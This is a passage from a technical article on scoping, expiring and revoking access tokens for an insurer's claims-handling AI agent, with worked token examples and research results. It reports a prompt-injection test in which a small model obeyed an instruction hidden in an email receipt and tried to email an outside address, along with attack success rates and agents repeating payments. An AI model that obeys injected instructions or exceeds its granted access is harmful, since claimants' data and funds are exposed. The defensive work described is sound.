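subject_token = (handler 117's sign-in token)
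actor_token   = (the claims agent's workload token)
audience      = claims-database
scope         = claims.read
```

The subject token represents the person for whom the program is making the request, and the actor token represents the program that will use the result. The server validates both. If its rules allow the combination, it can return a token like this one, to which the insurer has added the claim number:

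```
{
  "iss": "insurer-token-service",
  "sub": "handler-117",
  "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" },
  "aud": "claims-database",
  "file": "48213",
  "exp": 1796119500
}
```

The `sub` field names the handler and the `act` field names the agent. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity while it uses some of the handler's rights. In impersonation, the token names only the handler, so the database can't distinguish the agent from the handler.

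An impersonation token can be just as narrow and short-lived as a delegation token. But if the token doesn't name the agent, the database can't apply a rule that lets handlers approve small payments but not agents acting for them. Its log also won't show whether the handler or the agent acted. Logs have the same problem when an employee runs an agent on a laptop under the employee's own account, a practice that NIST criticises.

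The tokens included in a request affect which kind of token the server issues. Descope's *OAuth Token Exchange* explains that a subject token alone produces impersonation, because the request doesn't identify an actor. Adding an actor token makes delegation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the standard lets the server decide whether to name both the subject and the actor. The insurer should therefore inspect the tokens its server issues.

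A valid agent identity and a valid user identity don't prove that the agent is allowed to act for the user. The marketing department's agent has a valid workload identity, and a claim handler may have signed in to it to check a brochure. If the server accepted any valid pair, that agent could exchange the handler's token for access to claims. The vending service can prevent this with a rule that only the claims agent may act for claim handlers at the claims database. Or the sign-in service can add a `may_act` field to the handler's token, listing the programs that may exchange it.

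The standard also lets a server accept exchange requests from programs that haven't authenticated. Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token can then exchange it for others, as with Amazon's AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity.

#### The exchange with Salesforce

The shared assistant in AWS's example gets Salesforce records through an on-behalf-of exchange, which produces a token for the signed-in user. Suppose the insurer keeps claimants' contact details in Salesforce, and handler 117 asks for the phone number of the claimant on claim 48213.

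The host program sends the vending service the request reference and its workload token. The vending service already has the handler's sign-in token from the claims application, and it checks that the claims agent may act for this handler. It then asks Salesforce to exchange the sign-in token for an access token. Salesforce verifies the sign-in token, finds the handler's Salesforce account and returns an access token for that account. When the host program uses the access token, Salesforce's own sharing rules determine whether the handler may see the claimant's record.

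The standard request contains both tokens, so the vending service performs the exchange to keep the handler's sign-in token out of the host program.

The insurer doesn't have to copy Salesforce's sharing rules into its own system, where they would soon be out of date. But the new token probably allows more access than the question requires. It is limited to the scopes Salesforce offers and the records the handler is allowed to see, so it may give access to every contact on the handler's list.

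Salesforce also needs a rule for matching the handler to an account. Matching by email address is much safer here than in BodySnatcher, because the address comes from a signed token. But if the insurer gives a former employee's address to a new employee, the new employee may inherit the old account. Matching by a permanent employee identifier avoids this.

When an outside service requires users to grant access themselves, the agent platform sends the user a link to a consent page and stores the resulting token. According to heeki, the application must check that the person who grants access also started the request. Otherwise, handler 118 could start a request, persuade handler 117 to complete it, and gain access to handler 117's records. AgentCore releases a stored token only in response to a credential derived from both the agent's identity and the user's, which keeps different handlers'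 tokens separate.

### Tokens that work in one place

Suppose the claims agent also uses an outside service to look up car part prices. If the host program sends this service the same token it uses for claims, whoever runs the service can present that token to the claims database. An audience restriction in the `aud` field prevents this, because the claims database rejects a token that names the price service.

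RFC 8707, an extension to OAuth, lets a program requesting a token specify the intended recipient by putting the recipient's web address in a `resource` parameter. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to send this parameter and servers to reject tokens issued for another recipient. It also forbids servers from forwarding the tokens they receive to other services. A server that needs data from another service has to get a separate token, for example through token exchange.

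A token exchange request that lists several recipients covers every scope at every recipient. An `authorization_details` object similarly covers every combination of its actions and data types. The host program should therefore request separate tokens for reading claims and for sending mail.

### Tokens that only one program can use

An audience restriction doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the database it was issued for. Sender-constrained tokens are meant to prevent this, and NIST's August post recommends them as a defence against token theft. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers.

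Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is one method. The host program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The token contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the public key. With each request, the program sends the token and a short proof signed with the private key:

```
{
  "jti": "e7a1c2",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://claims.insurer.example/claims/48213",
  "iat": 1796119260,
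  "ath": "(hash of the token)"
}
```

The recipient checks that the signing key matches the hash in the token, that the proof's method and address match the request, and that the proof is recent. It can also store the proof's `jti` identifier and reject any reuse. A thief who copied only the token couldn't produce a new proof.

The proof doesn't cover the request's body, most of its headers, or its query string, which is the part of a web address after the question mark. If the address ends in `/claims/48213?fields=estimate`, a compromised gateway between the host program and the database could change `estimate` to `medical_report`, and the proof would still be valid. If the claim number were in the body, the gateway could change that too.

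A token scoped to one record would still prevent access to another claim, and a field limit in the token would protect the medical report. The insurer could also use HTTP Message Signatures, a separate standard in which the signature can cover the query string, chosen headers and a hash of the body.

Mutual TLS binds the token to a certificate instead. Only the server presents a certificate in an ordinary encrypted web connection, but in mutual TLS the host program presents one too, and the recipient compares it with a hash in the token. A certificate issued through SPIFFE works for this, so the insurer doesn't need a separate system of keys.

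The connection protects the whole request, but only up to the point where the connection ends. If that is at a gateway, the database receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The gateway must either check the token itself or forward details of the agent's certificate, often in a header that the database has to trust.

The AWS credentials in the insurer's DynamoDB design work differently from DPoP and mutual TLS. The host program signs each query with a secret key, and the signature covers the query string and body as well as the address. But the vending service sends the secret key with the session token, so a thief who copies the whole credential can sign queries too. DPoP and mutual TLS also do not stop an attacker who controls the host program, because the attacker can use the private key from there.

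### Work with no user present

Handler 117 asks the agent to check at 2 a.m. every night whether hospitals have sent any medical reports. At that hour the handler isn't signed in, and the token from the afternoon has expired.

The agent could run the job under its own identity. It would then be acting for itself, so this would be neither delegation nor impersonation as the token exchange standard defines them. This approach works well if the job needs only one status field from each open claim and sends each handler the results for their own list. If the job has to read complete files for all 200 handlers, the agent again needs access to all 50,000 claims.

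Another option is a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program uses to get new access tokens. Jones and colleagues allow a server to issue one for work that continues after the user has left. Anyone who steals it may also be able to get new tokens until it expires. The insurer would also have to store one for every handler who schedules a job.

The insurer could instead store the handler's instruction. When handler 117 creates the nightly job, the vending service records the handler, the agent, the permitted template and an end date. At two o'clock, the scheduler proves its workload identity and sends the record's number. The vending service checks that handler 117 still works for the insurer, looks up the current assignment list and issues tokens for the claims on it. The scheduler can't substitute another handler's name, because it sends only the number, and the service created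 the record while the handler was present. The log should show that the handler was absent when the job ran, so an investigator doesn't conclude that the handler read the claims personally.

Asking the handler to approve each run on a phone would confirm that the handler still wants it, but requests at two in the morning would be unwelcome. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that such approval requests, which the OpenID Foundation has proposed for agents, can keep up with autonomous work. NIST compares the likely result to attacks that flood people with sign-in prompts until they approve one to make the prompts stop. Approval is more useful for unusual actions, such as when a nightly job proposes a payment.

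### Chains of agents

The claims agent may pass part of a task to another agent, such as one that drafts letters. Token exchange can record this by placing one `act` field inside another:

```
"sub": "handler-117",
"act": {
  "sub": "letter-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the letter agent, which now holds the token, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that passed it the work. This helps an investigator, but it doesn't limit what the letter agent can open. Under the standard, the recipient must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow access. If the scope stays the same, the letter agent can read everything the claims agent could. Revoking the first token doesn't automatically revoke the second.

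In Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, software outside the model narrows the scope at every step. The letter agent gets only the permissions that are in both the claims agent's current scope and the letter agent's own role:

| | Data | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agent's scope for this question | Estimate, address and medical report on 48213 | Read, update |
| Letter agent's role | Estimates, addresses and letter templates | Read, send |
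| Letter agent's resulting scope | Estimate and address on 48213 | Read |

If either agent is prohibited from combining two actions, such as reading confidential files and sending external email, the letter agent is also prohibited from combining them.

Muruaga also gives each resource a damage score and sets a total that the chain may use. Each agent inherits the amount already spent, so a compromised agent can't reset the total by passing the work on. If B(i) is the set of resources that agent i can still reach, then

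B(i) ⊆ B(i − 1)

The proof follows from the two rules, since an intersection can't add resources and inheriting the spent amount can only reduce what remains.

The table also shows that the letter agent has lost the letter templates and the permission to send, because the claims agent never had them. Under strict narrowing, the insurer would have to give both to the claims agent so that it could pass them on, even though that agent reads untrusted invoices. It may be safer to narrow only the access to claims and let the letter agent open the templates under its own identity. A separate approved step could send the letter.

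Muruaga tested 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all produced the expected result. These tests show that the code follows the model, but they can't show whether a company will define suitable roles. The attack tests mostly measured the other rules. On one benchmark, a complete list of prohibited combinations blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

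Of 510 attacks on the same benchmark that tried to cause harm directly, 60.4% still succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action with harmful values. Changing a claim number could be such an attack, so a chain still needs record-scoped tokens. The restrictions also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed in 949 test cases, by 8.6 percentage points when the system could obtain simulated human approval and by 13.9 points when it couldn't.

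There is no common way to check these identities across companies yet. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but not longer chains. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to identify actors across different kinds of token, which existing standards don't define. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, another specification still in development, as a possible way to carry a request's limits along a chain and narrow them at each step.

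Within its own systems, the insurer can require the letter agent to present its workload identity and the claims agent's token to the vending service. The service can then check the assignment list again and issue a new token for the estimate and address on 48213. The claims agent should not simply forward its own token, even if both agents run on the same machine.

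## How long should a token last?

Every token the vending service issues needs an expiry time. A token for claim 48213 that still works an hour after handler 117 has an answer is no longer useful to the handler, but a thief or a misled agent could still use it. If the token expires too soon, the agent either fails in the middle of a task or has to keep requesting new tokens, so it stops working whenever the vending service does.

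Suppose the vending service issues 24,000 tokens an hour at busy times, or 120 per handler. That is 400 tokens a minute. The number of live tokens at any moment is the rate of issue multiplied by the token lifetime, so about 6,000 are live if each lasts 15 minutes and about 400 if each lasts one minute.

A thief who copies a token at a random point in its life has T/2 minutes left to use it on average, or 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token. An attacker who copies every live token at once therefore gets

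λT × T/2 = λT²/2

token-minutes of access. That is 45,000 with a 15-minute lifetime and 200 with a one-minute lifetime, so making the lifetime 15 times shorter reduces the access 225 times.

This calculation assumes that the attacker copies the tokens once and leaves. An attacker who controls the host program for an hour collects all 24,000 tokens, however short their lifetimes. An attacker who is ready to use a token also needs less than a second to read one claim. A short lifetime helps most when there is a delay before the token is used, for example when someone finds it in yesterday's log file. It also limits repeated use, such as returning to a claim to look for new letters.

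Shorter lifetimes add less work for the insurer's vending service than for many others, because most of its tokens open only one claim and the agent needs a new token for each claim anyway. The extra work comes from long tasks, since an hour spent on one large file takes four 15-minute tokens or 60 one-minute tokens. Long lifetimes also give little protection if the vending service fails, because the agent can continue with claims it has already opened but can't open another.

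### Matching the lifetime to the work

General advice on token lifetimes often starts at an hour. NIST's draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) recommends at most one hour for access tokens, and less for riskier resources. *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* (Hardt, Ardizzione and colleagues, 2025) gives research organisations a default of one hour, a minimum of 15 minutes and a maximum of six hours. These figures are for tokens that a server checks by their signature, without contacting the issuer. The one-hour default is typically long enough for a user to log in and reach a service, and the six-hour maximum matches typical incident response times. Neither reason is very relevant to an agent that reads one record, and the guide excludes long chains of automated delegation.

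Raut (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice*, instead bases a token's lifetime on how long requests take. This draft from an Amazon author covers transaction tokens, which carry a request's limits between a company's internal services. Raut advises companies to measure request times, set the lifetime somewhat above the 99th percentile, and keep it under five minutes. If the insurer set the lifetime exactly at the 99th percentile, about 240 of its 24,000 tokens an hour would expire before their requests finished.

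The insurer can also use shorter-lived tokens by issuing them later. In its design, the host program requests a token after the model has chosen a tool call, so the token only has to last for a database query. A minute should be ample for one record. If the host program requested the token when the handler submitted the question, it would also have to last while the model chose a tool call.

NIST's advice implies different token lifetimes for different data, but Raut prefers a single lifetime because it makes expiry problems easier to trace. The insurer could issue one-minute tokens for all ordinary questions and treat long jobs separately.

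### Limits set by the issuer

The insurer can't always choose a one-minute lifetime, because the issuer may not offer it. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives the limits for Amazon's temporary credentials, and AWS lists a much higher maximum for another operation, GetFederationToken. The tokens GitHub issues to apps that work with code repositories expire after an hour.

| Credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
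|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role, requested with AssumeRole or AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, set for each role |
| AWS role, requested with another role's credentials | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| AWS GetFederationToken, called by an IAM user | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| GitHub app installation token | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

If the vending service's code omits the duration, AWS returns a credential that lasts an hour, four times as long as necessary. Programmers can miss this mistake because everything appears to work. A request for too long a lifetime is easier to notice because, according to AWS's *AssumeRole*, the call fails if the duration exceeds the role's maximum.

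The second row matters if the vending service runs under its own role and uses that role to take on the one that reads claims. AWS calls this role chaining. The one-hour cap then applies even if an administrator has set the second role's maximum to 12 hours.

#### When the minimum is too long

If the database query takes one second, a 15-minute credential remains valid for another 899. The vending service can't ask STS for less, but it can make the permissions end earlier. AWS's *Allows access based on date and time* shows a policy that permits actions only between two dates. The vending service could add a similar condition to the session policy for claim 48213:

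```
"DateLessThan": {
  "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-01T10:01:00Z"
}
```

IAM would then refuse queries from 10:01 on, even though the credential would last until 10:15. This works only if the vending service calls STS rather than the agent, because an attacker who controlled the agent's code could leave the condition out.

GitHub lets a program limit a token to particular permissions and up to 500 named repositories, but the program can't set the token to expire after a minute. A company could keep GitHub's one-hour token in a gateway and give the agent a one-minute token that only the gateway accepts. The gateway would check the one-minute token, then make the call with the GitHub token. It could also cancel a token after use if the issuer allows that.

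#### Clocks that disagree

Very short lifetimes need accurate clocks. If the vending service's clock is 70 seconds slow, a one-minute token has already expired when the database receives it. If the database's clock is slow instead, the token lasts too long. Allowing leeway on the expiry time reduces the first problem but worsens the second, since five minutes of leeway makes a one-minute token last six minutes.

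The insurer should therefore synchronise its clocks and allow only a few seconds of leeway. The host program's clock must also be accurate, because AWS requires a signed request to arrive within five minutes of its timestamp. If that clock is six minutes slow, AWS will reject the program's requests even when the credential is new.

### Renewing a token

A request to summarise the complaints in all of handler 117's letters this month may take 20 minutes, so the agent will need to renew a short-lived token. Some client libraries do this automatically, such as GitHub's, which generates a new token when the old one expires. If nobody checks permissions at renewal, 20 one-minute tokens give the agent the same access as one 20-minute token.

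The issuer can at least stop renewing a token. NIST considers this an advantage of refresh tokens, because a provider can interrupt access without making every access token revocable. To detect when renewal should stop, the vending service should repeat its full check each time, including the handler's sign-in and the assignment list.

Unless something ends access early, a permission change can take up to a token's full lifetime to have an effect. Suppose the vending service issues a token for claim 48213 at 10:05, and a supervisor gives the claim to another handler at 10:07. A 15-minute token keeps working until 10:20, but a one-minute token has expired by 10:07, and the service refuses to renew it.

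Raut is stricter and says that a service must not automatically request a new token when one expires during a request. It should report the failure, because the expiry may mean that the chain of calls is too long or that something is running slowly. This makes sense for services that normally take a predictable time, but an agent may read three letters for one question and 300 for the next. The insurer should therefore let the agent renew tokens during a long task but treat expiry during a single read as a fault.

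For work that pauses for hours or days, Raut proposes a voucher that lasts between 24 hours and a week. A worker program exchanges the voucher, which gives no access to data itself, for a new short-lived token. During the exchange, the token service should check whether anything has changed, such as a user withdrawing consent. The voucher also has a final expiry date that exchanges can't extend. The insurer's stored instruction for the nightly check for medical reports serves much the same purpose, but it never leaves the vending service.

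#### An outer limit

Renewals need an overall limit too. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe the gateway through which more than 12,000 PayPal developers use language models. When a user works through another platform, such as an agent tool, a service exchanges the user's sign-in token for a gateway token. Its expiry time is the earlier of two limits:

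expiry = min(now + platform's maximum lifetime, expiry of the sign-in token)

The platform can request any number of new tokens, but none will expire later than the sign-in token the platform presents. If handler 117's sign-in token expired at 17:00, a 15-minute token requested at 16:58 would last two minutes. PayPal's rule would also remove the extra hour an attacker could gain in the AgentCore example.

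AWS has a similar rule for people who switch roles in its web console. A user who has been signed in for 10 hours of a 12-hour session gets only two hours in the new role, even if the role allows five.

In the draft standard *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a token lasts minutes or less but may outlive the token that the program presented to get it, if the issuer's policy permits. This lets a request that starts just before the sign-in expires finish normally. Repeated replacements could also extend access, so the draft forbids replacing an expired token and recommends a limit on replacements that extend the lifetime.

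PayPal's rule suits the insurer better because the claims application can renew the handler's sign-in before it submits a long question. With DynamoDB, the vending service would have to use the date condition to enforce the 17:00 limit, since STS can't issue a two-minute credential.

### Reusing a token

Handler 117 may ask five questions about the same claim in ten minutes. If the host program reuses the first token, it avoids four requests to the vending service, but it also skips four checks of the assignment list.

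The vending service could store the AWS credential instead. It would still check the list for every question, but reusing a stored credential would avoid a call to STS. It should keep a separate credential for each combination of handler, claim, agent, permitted operations and template version, and discard any that are about to expire. A one-minute date condition leaves little time for reuse, so the insurer has to choose between the shorter limit and fewer calls to STS.

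Stored data needs the same care. If the host program keeps a copy of claim 48213 after answering handler 117 and later shows it to handler 118, the database never receives the second request and so can't refuse it. Raut therefore recommends that services storing data consider filing it under the token's context as well.

A shared agent can also mix up tokens when it handles several questions at once. The wrong token may not cause an error, so one handler could receive data under another's rights without anybody noticing. Raut requires programs to store each token with its request, never in shared memory. He also recommends testing with many simultaneous requests and checking for a leftover token at the start of each one.

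### Permissions that outlast their use

A lifetime in minutes doesn't show how much unnecessary access an agent has during a task. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this by counting steps. If Aₜ is the set of permissions available at step t, and Pₜ is the set that the step needs, the exposure over the whole task is

Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

One unnecessary permission that remains available for one step adds one capability-step. Yu and colleagues compared four ways of granting permissions:

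- Full access gives the agent every permission in that area of work for the whole task.
- Static task scope gives it everything the task needs, from start to finish.
- On-demand access adds each permission when the agent first needs it and never removes it.
- A step lease gives it only what the current step needs and removes it afterwards.

Their worked example has three steps, in which an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message.

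| Step | Static task scope | On-demand access | Step lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | read, configure, send | read | read |
| Configure | read, configure, send | read, configure | configure |
| Send | read, configure, send | read, configure, send | send |
| Exposure | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |

Under static task scope, half of the exposure comes from permissions the agent received too early and half from permissions it kept after their last use. On-demand access removes only the exposure from permissions received too early.

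Yu and colleagues then ran 12 workflows of four to seven steps, divided equally between storage, communication and cloud operations. These are the averages:

| Regime | Exposure in capability-steps | Part due to permissions kept after their last use | Permissions still available at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Static task scope | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| On-demand access | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
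| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three regimes have the same 13 capability-steps of leftover access. Only expiry or revocation can remove this access, so reducing the scope or granting permissions later doesn't affect it.

These results follow from the design of the researchers' workflows, in which each step needs one permission and no permission repeats. A task with n steps therefore has an exposure of n(n − 1) under static task scope and half that with on-demand access. Because exposure grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, leftover permissions matter more in long tasks. If the insurer's agent finishes a six-step task in 30 seconds and each token lasts 15 minutes, no token expires before the task ends, so exposure is the same as under on-demand access without expiry.

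The step lease scores zero because it uses the researchers' own list of what each step needs. A real vending service has no such list, so zero is the best possible result and not a prediction. The workflows also contain no branches or retries, which are common in agents' work.

In a separate test, Qwen2 7B, a small language model from 2024, chose the actions in a simulated email task. The task was to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the approved email was sent contained an instruction to send another email to an outside address. The model attempted to send that email in all 12. It went out in all nine of those runs under the three regimes that kept the permission to send, and in none of the three with a step lease. The model completed the required actions in all 24 runs.

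This shows that expiry can stop an attack, but it is very limited evidence of how often it would. Yu and colleagues tested one model, one task and one malicious instruction, and the three runs in each group followed the same sequence of actions. The simulator also checked only the permission's name, not the recipient. If the instruction had arrived before the approved email was sent, the step lease would probably have let the agent send an email to the wrong address. Preventing that would require a token limited to the right recipient.

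### Tokens that work only once

A single-use token stops working after its first use, so the vending service doesn't have to predict how long a step will take. The database records the token's identifier and refuses the token if it appears again. It can delete the identifier once the token would have expired. At 24,000 tokens an hour, the database stores about 400 identifiers if tokens last one minute, or 6,000 if they last 15 minutes.

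The list is small, but every server that accepts the token has to share it. If two servers keep separate lists, each will accept the token once. Tulshibagwale and colleagues say that strict single-use checks protect very well against replay but aren't always feasible because of this sharing. A thief who uses the token before the agent does will still get in, although the agent's request will then fail, which may alert someone.

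A larger problem is that single-use tokens don't stop an agent from repeating an action such as a payment. Suppose a supervisor approves a payment of £500 to the garage. The agent receives a single-use token and makes the payment, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks to make the payment again, the vending service issues another single-use token, and the garage receives £1,000.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat a request when the outcome of the first is uncertain. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions. In 10,152 runs, the agents requested an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. A system that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token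 every time.

To prevent this, the issuer has to keep a permanent record of the approval as well as the token. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, the payment would work like this:

1. The service records the action, the supervisor's approval and the number of times the agent may act on it, here once. A second request finds the same record and doesn't create another permission.
2. Before the agent pays, the service marks the permission as in use and creates a fixed key for the payment. If two copies of the agent try at once, only one can continue.
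3. The agent sends the key to the bank with the payment. If the confirmation gets lost, it tries again with the same key.
4. The bank recognises the key and returns the first result instead of paying again. The service then marks the permission as used.

The bank must recognise repeated keys because, if the agent's program crashes after the bank has paid but before the service has recorded it, the service can't tell whether the payment went through. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted their system in 12,000 tests, and actions were duplicated only when the receiving system didn't recognise repeated keys. An ordinary server database with the same records worked just as well as their special token, so the protection comes from the records.

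The service also has to recognise when two descriptions refer to the same action, such as when one gives the amount as "£500" and the other as "500.00 GBP". In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs the system failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules produced no false matches in 324 pairs of different calls.

For payments and letters, the insurer should record each approval and make sure that the receiving system recognises repeated requests. It doesn't need these safeguards when the agent reads a claim, because reading it twice does no harm. After a timeout, the vending service can check the assignment list again and issue another one-minute token.

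## How can access be withdrawn before a token expires?

At 10:00 the vending service issues a 15-minute token for claim 48213. At 10:05 a supervisor moves the claim from handler 117 to handler 118. The vending service will refuse handler 117's next request for a token, but the old token still opens the file until 10:15.

Waiting for the token to expire is usually good enough here. Handler 117 could have read the whole file at 10:04, so ten more minutes of access would expose little except new letters.

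Waiting for tokens to expire is a poor choice if the insurer has just dismissed a handler for selling claimants' addresses, or if someone has taken over the agent's host program. At busy times, one handler has about 30 valid 15-minute tokens, and the host program holds about 6,000. Even a one-minute token leaves enough time to make a payment, which takes less than a second.

Whatever the reason for withdrawing access, the insurer should change the assignment list or block the handler before revoking tokens. Otherwise, the agent can get a replacement token between the two steps.

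### Looking the token up

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of token. A self-contained token, such as a signed JSON Web Token, carries everything the database needs, so the database never contacts the issuer and doesn't detect a withdrawal. A handle is a string that refers to a record at the issuer. The database has to look up that record each time it receives the handle, so the issuer can end access by changing the record.

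Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines a standard way to do the lookup, known as RFC 7662. It works with both kinds of token. If the insurer used it for the gateway in front of a PostgreSQL database, a read would go like this:

1. The gateway receives a token from the agent's host program and sends it to the vending service, along with a credential of its own. Without that credential, an attacker could submit guesses until one turned out to be a valid token.
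2. The vending service checks the token's signature and expiry, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether this gateway may accept it.
3. If the token passes, the reply contains `"active": true` and can also give the user, scope and expiry. Otherwise the reply is only `{"active": false}`, whether the token has expired, been withdrawn or never existed.
4. The gateway allows or refuses the read.

Richer leaves the exact meaning of "active" to the issuer. The vending service could therefore check the assignment list in the second step, and handler 117's token would stop working at 10:05 without anyone revoking it. If the service checks only expiry and past revocations, some program has to revoke the token when the supervisor moves the claim.

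If the agent uses each of its 24,000 tokens an hour for three reads, the vending service has to answer 20 lookups a second. The gateway can reduce this load by caching replies, but a revoked token then works until the cached reply expires. Richer forbids caching a reply past the token's expiry and suggests that highly sensitive systems may prefer not to cache replies.

The gateway also needs a rule for when the vending service doesn't answer. If the gateway refuses the read, an outage stops all work, even with tokens that are seconds old. If it accepts any token with a valid signature, someone with a revoked token can get in by overloading the vending service. For files with medical reports and bank details, the insurer should probably refuse the read. The insurer can't use introspection with DynamoDB, because AWS's permission system doesn't check credentials with a customer's own service.

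### Asking the issuer to revoke

RFC 7009, a 2013 standard, lets a program notify the issuer that it no longer needs a token. The program sends the token and its own credentials to a revocation address. The issuer checks that it issued the token to that program, then invalidates the token. The issuer reports success even if the token was already invalid, since the result is the same. If the issuer answers with error 503, the program must assume that the token still works and try again later.

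Lodderstedt and colleagues intended the request for abandoned tokens, such as those left over when a user logs out or removes an app, and don't present it as a defence against theft. The insurer's host program could send it after each answer, so that a 15-minute token lasted only seconds. But an attacker who controlled the host program wouldn't send it, and nobody else can send it on the program's behalf, so the vending service needs a separate command for supervisors and security staff.

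Revoking one token doesn't always revoke related ones. If a program revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those from the same grant. The standard recommends that issuers be able to revoke access tokens but doesn't require it. If the program revokes an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and whoever holds the refresh token can use it to get a new access token.

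A successful reply to a revocation request also does not show that a database that checks self-contained tokens itself will reject the token. The issuer has to inform the database in some other way.

### Deny lists and cut-off times

One way to withdraw access early is a deny list, which the issuer sends to every database that accepts its tokens. Each database still checks a token's signature, then looks for the token's identifier on the list. As with single-use tokens, the database can delete each entry once the token expires. An entry can also name a handler, which blocks all 30 of that handler's tokens at once.

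AWS's documentation seems to disagree with itself about whether this is possible. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that nobody can revoke a temporary credential after issue, while AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that customers can. In practice the credential stays valid, but AWS works out its permissions again at each request, so an administrator can reduce them to nothing. This policy statement would do that for handler 117:

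```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": { "aws:SourceIdentity": ["handler-117"] }
  }
}
```

Blocking by source identity works only if the vending service set that identity when it requested the credential. Nobody can change the source identity afterwards, and it carries over if a program uses the credential to take on another role, although the session name can change at that point. An administrator can also block a single session by name, which would end handler 117's access to claim 48213 without affecting access to other claims.

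AWS warns that policy changes may not take effect for a few minutes. A credential with a one-minute date condition would probably stop working before the change took effect, so blocking it would gain nothing.

Another method is to refuse every credential issued before a certain time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches such a rule to a role. The insurer doesn't have to know which of the 6,000 live credentials an attacker has copied, because the rule blocks them all, though this also interrupts all 200 handlers. Legitimate work resumes automatically once the host program discards its stored credentials and requests new ones, with the vending service checking each request against the assignment list.

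AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future to catch credentials issued while the rule is still spreading. At 400 tokens a minute, about 200 new credentials would therefore be unusable from the start. The cut-off doesn't stop an attacker who can still obtain credentials after it, so the insurer has to block that access first. With its own signed tokens, the insurer could store a separate cut-off time for each handler. That takes only 200 stored values, and revoking one handler's tokens wouldn't affect anyone else.

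The insurer should test whichever method it chooses. S3 Access Grants is an Amazon service that issues temporary credentials for stored files, and AWS's *Delete a grant* says that deleting a grant ends its holder's access. But a customer reported in AWS re:Post's *temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant* that a credential kept working until its hour was up, even after the customer had deleted the grant and added a rule against older sessions. According to a reply, the storage service checks the credential but not whether the grant still exists. This is one user's experience, and a mistake in the added rule may explain part of it.

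### Messages between services

Handler 117 may also have a live token at Salesforce, where the insurer keeps contact details but can't edit the deny list. The OpenID Foundation (2025) has approved three standards for telling other services about such changes. The Shared Signals Framework covers how the messages are delivered, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a user's session, and RISC covers changes to an account's security.

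If the insurer dismissed handler 117, its sign-in service would send a message called a security event token to each service that had registered for such events. This token grants no access. Each service would verify the message and end the handler's sessions. Tulshibagwale (2025) explains that sender and receiver agree beforehand on the kinds of event, the people covered and the delivery method, and can test whether the connection still works. The test matters because delivery is asynchronous, and a service that receives no message will keep accepting the handler's token.

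These standards work better when a handler is dismissed than when a claim is reassigned, because they deal with sessions and accounts. Products that support them may also differ in the details. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), in September 2026 the working group was still revising a profile meant to make CAEP products work together, and the review has to start again.

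The methods compare as follows for the claim that changed hands at 10:05. The 30-second cache and the 10-second updates are example settings.

| Method | When the 10:00 token stops working | Extra work | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 10:15 | None | It still stops at 10:15 |
| Introspection without a cache | 10:05 | One lookup per read | The gateway refuses all reads or risks accepting revoked tokens |
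| Introspection with a 30-second cache | By 10:05:30 | Fewer lookups | The same, once cached replies run out |
| Deny list, updated every 10 seconds | By 10:05:10 | One local check per read | New entries don't arrive, so it may work until 10:15 |
| AWS policy | Possibly a few minutes later | One policy change | Not affected, since AWS enforces the policy |
| Shared signal | When the message arrives | One message per change | No message arrives, so it works until 10:15 |

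### One token, one person or one agent

The insurer also has to decide how much to withdraw.

| Event | What the insurer withdraws | What should keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 48213 moves to handler 118 | Handler 117's tokens for that claim | Handler 117's other 249 claims |
| Handler 117 leaves | The sign-in, refresh tokens, scheduled jobs and all live tokens | The other 199 handlers |
| An attacker takes over the claims agent | The agent's workload identity and every token it holds | The claims application and other agents |
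| The claims agent may no longer pass work to the letter agent | That delegation and whatever depends on it | The letter agent's work for others |

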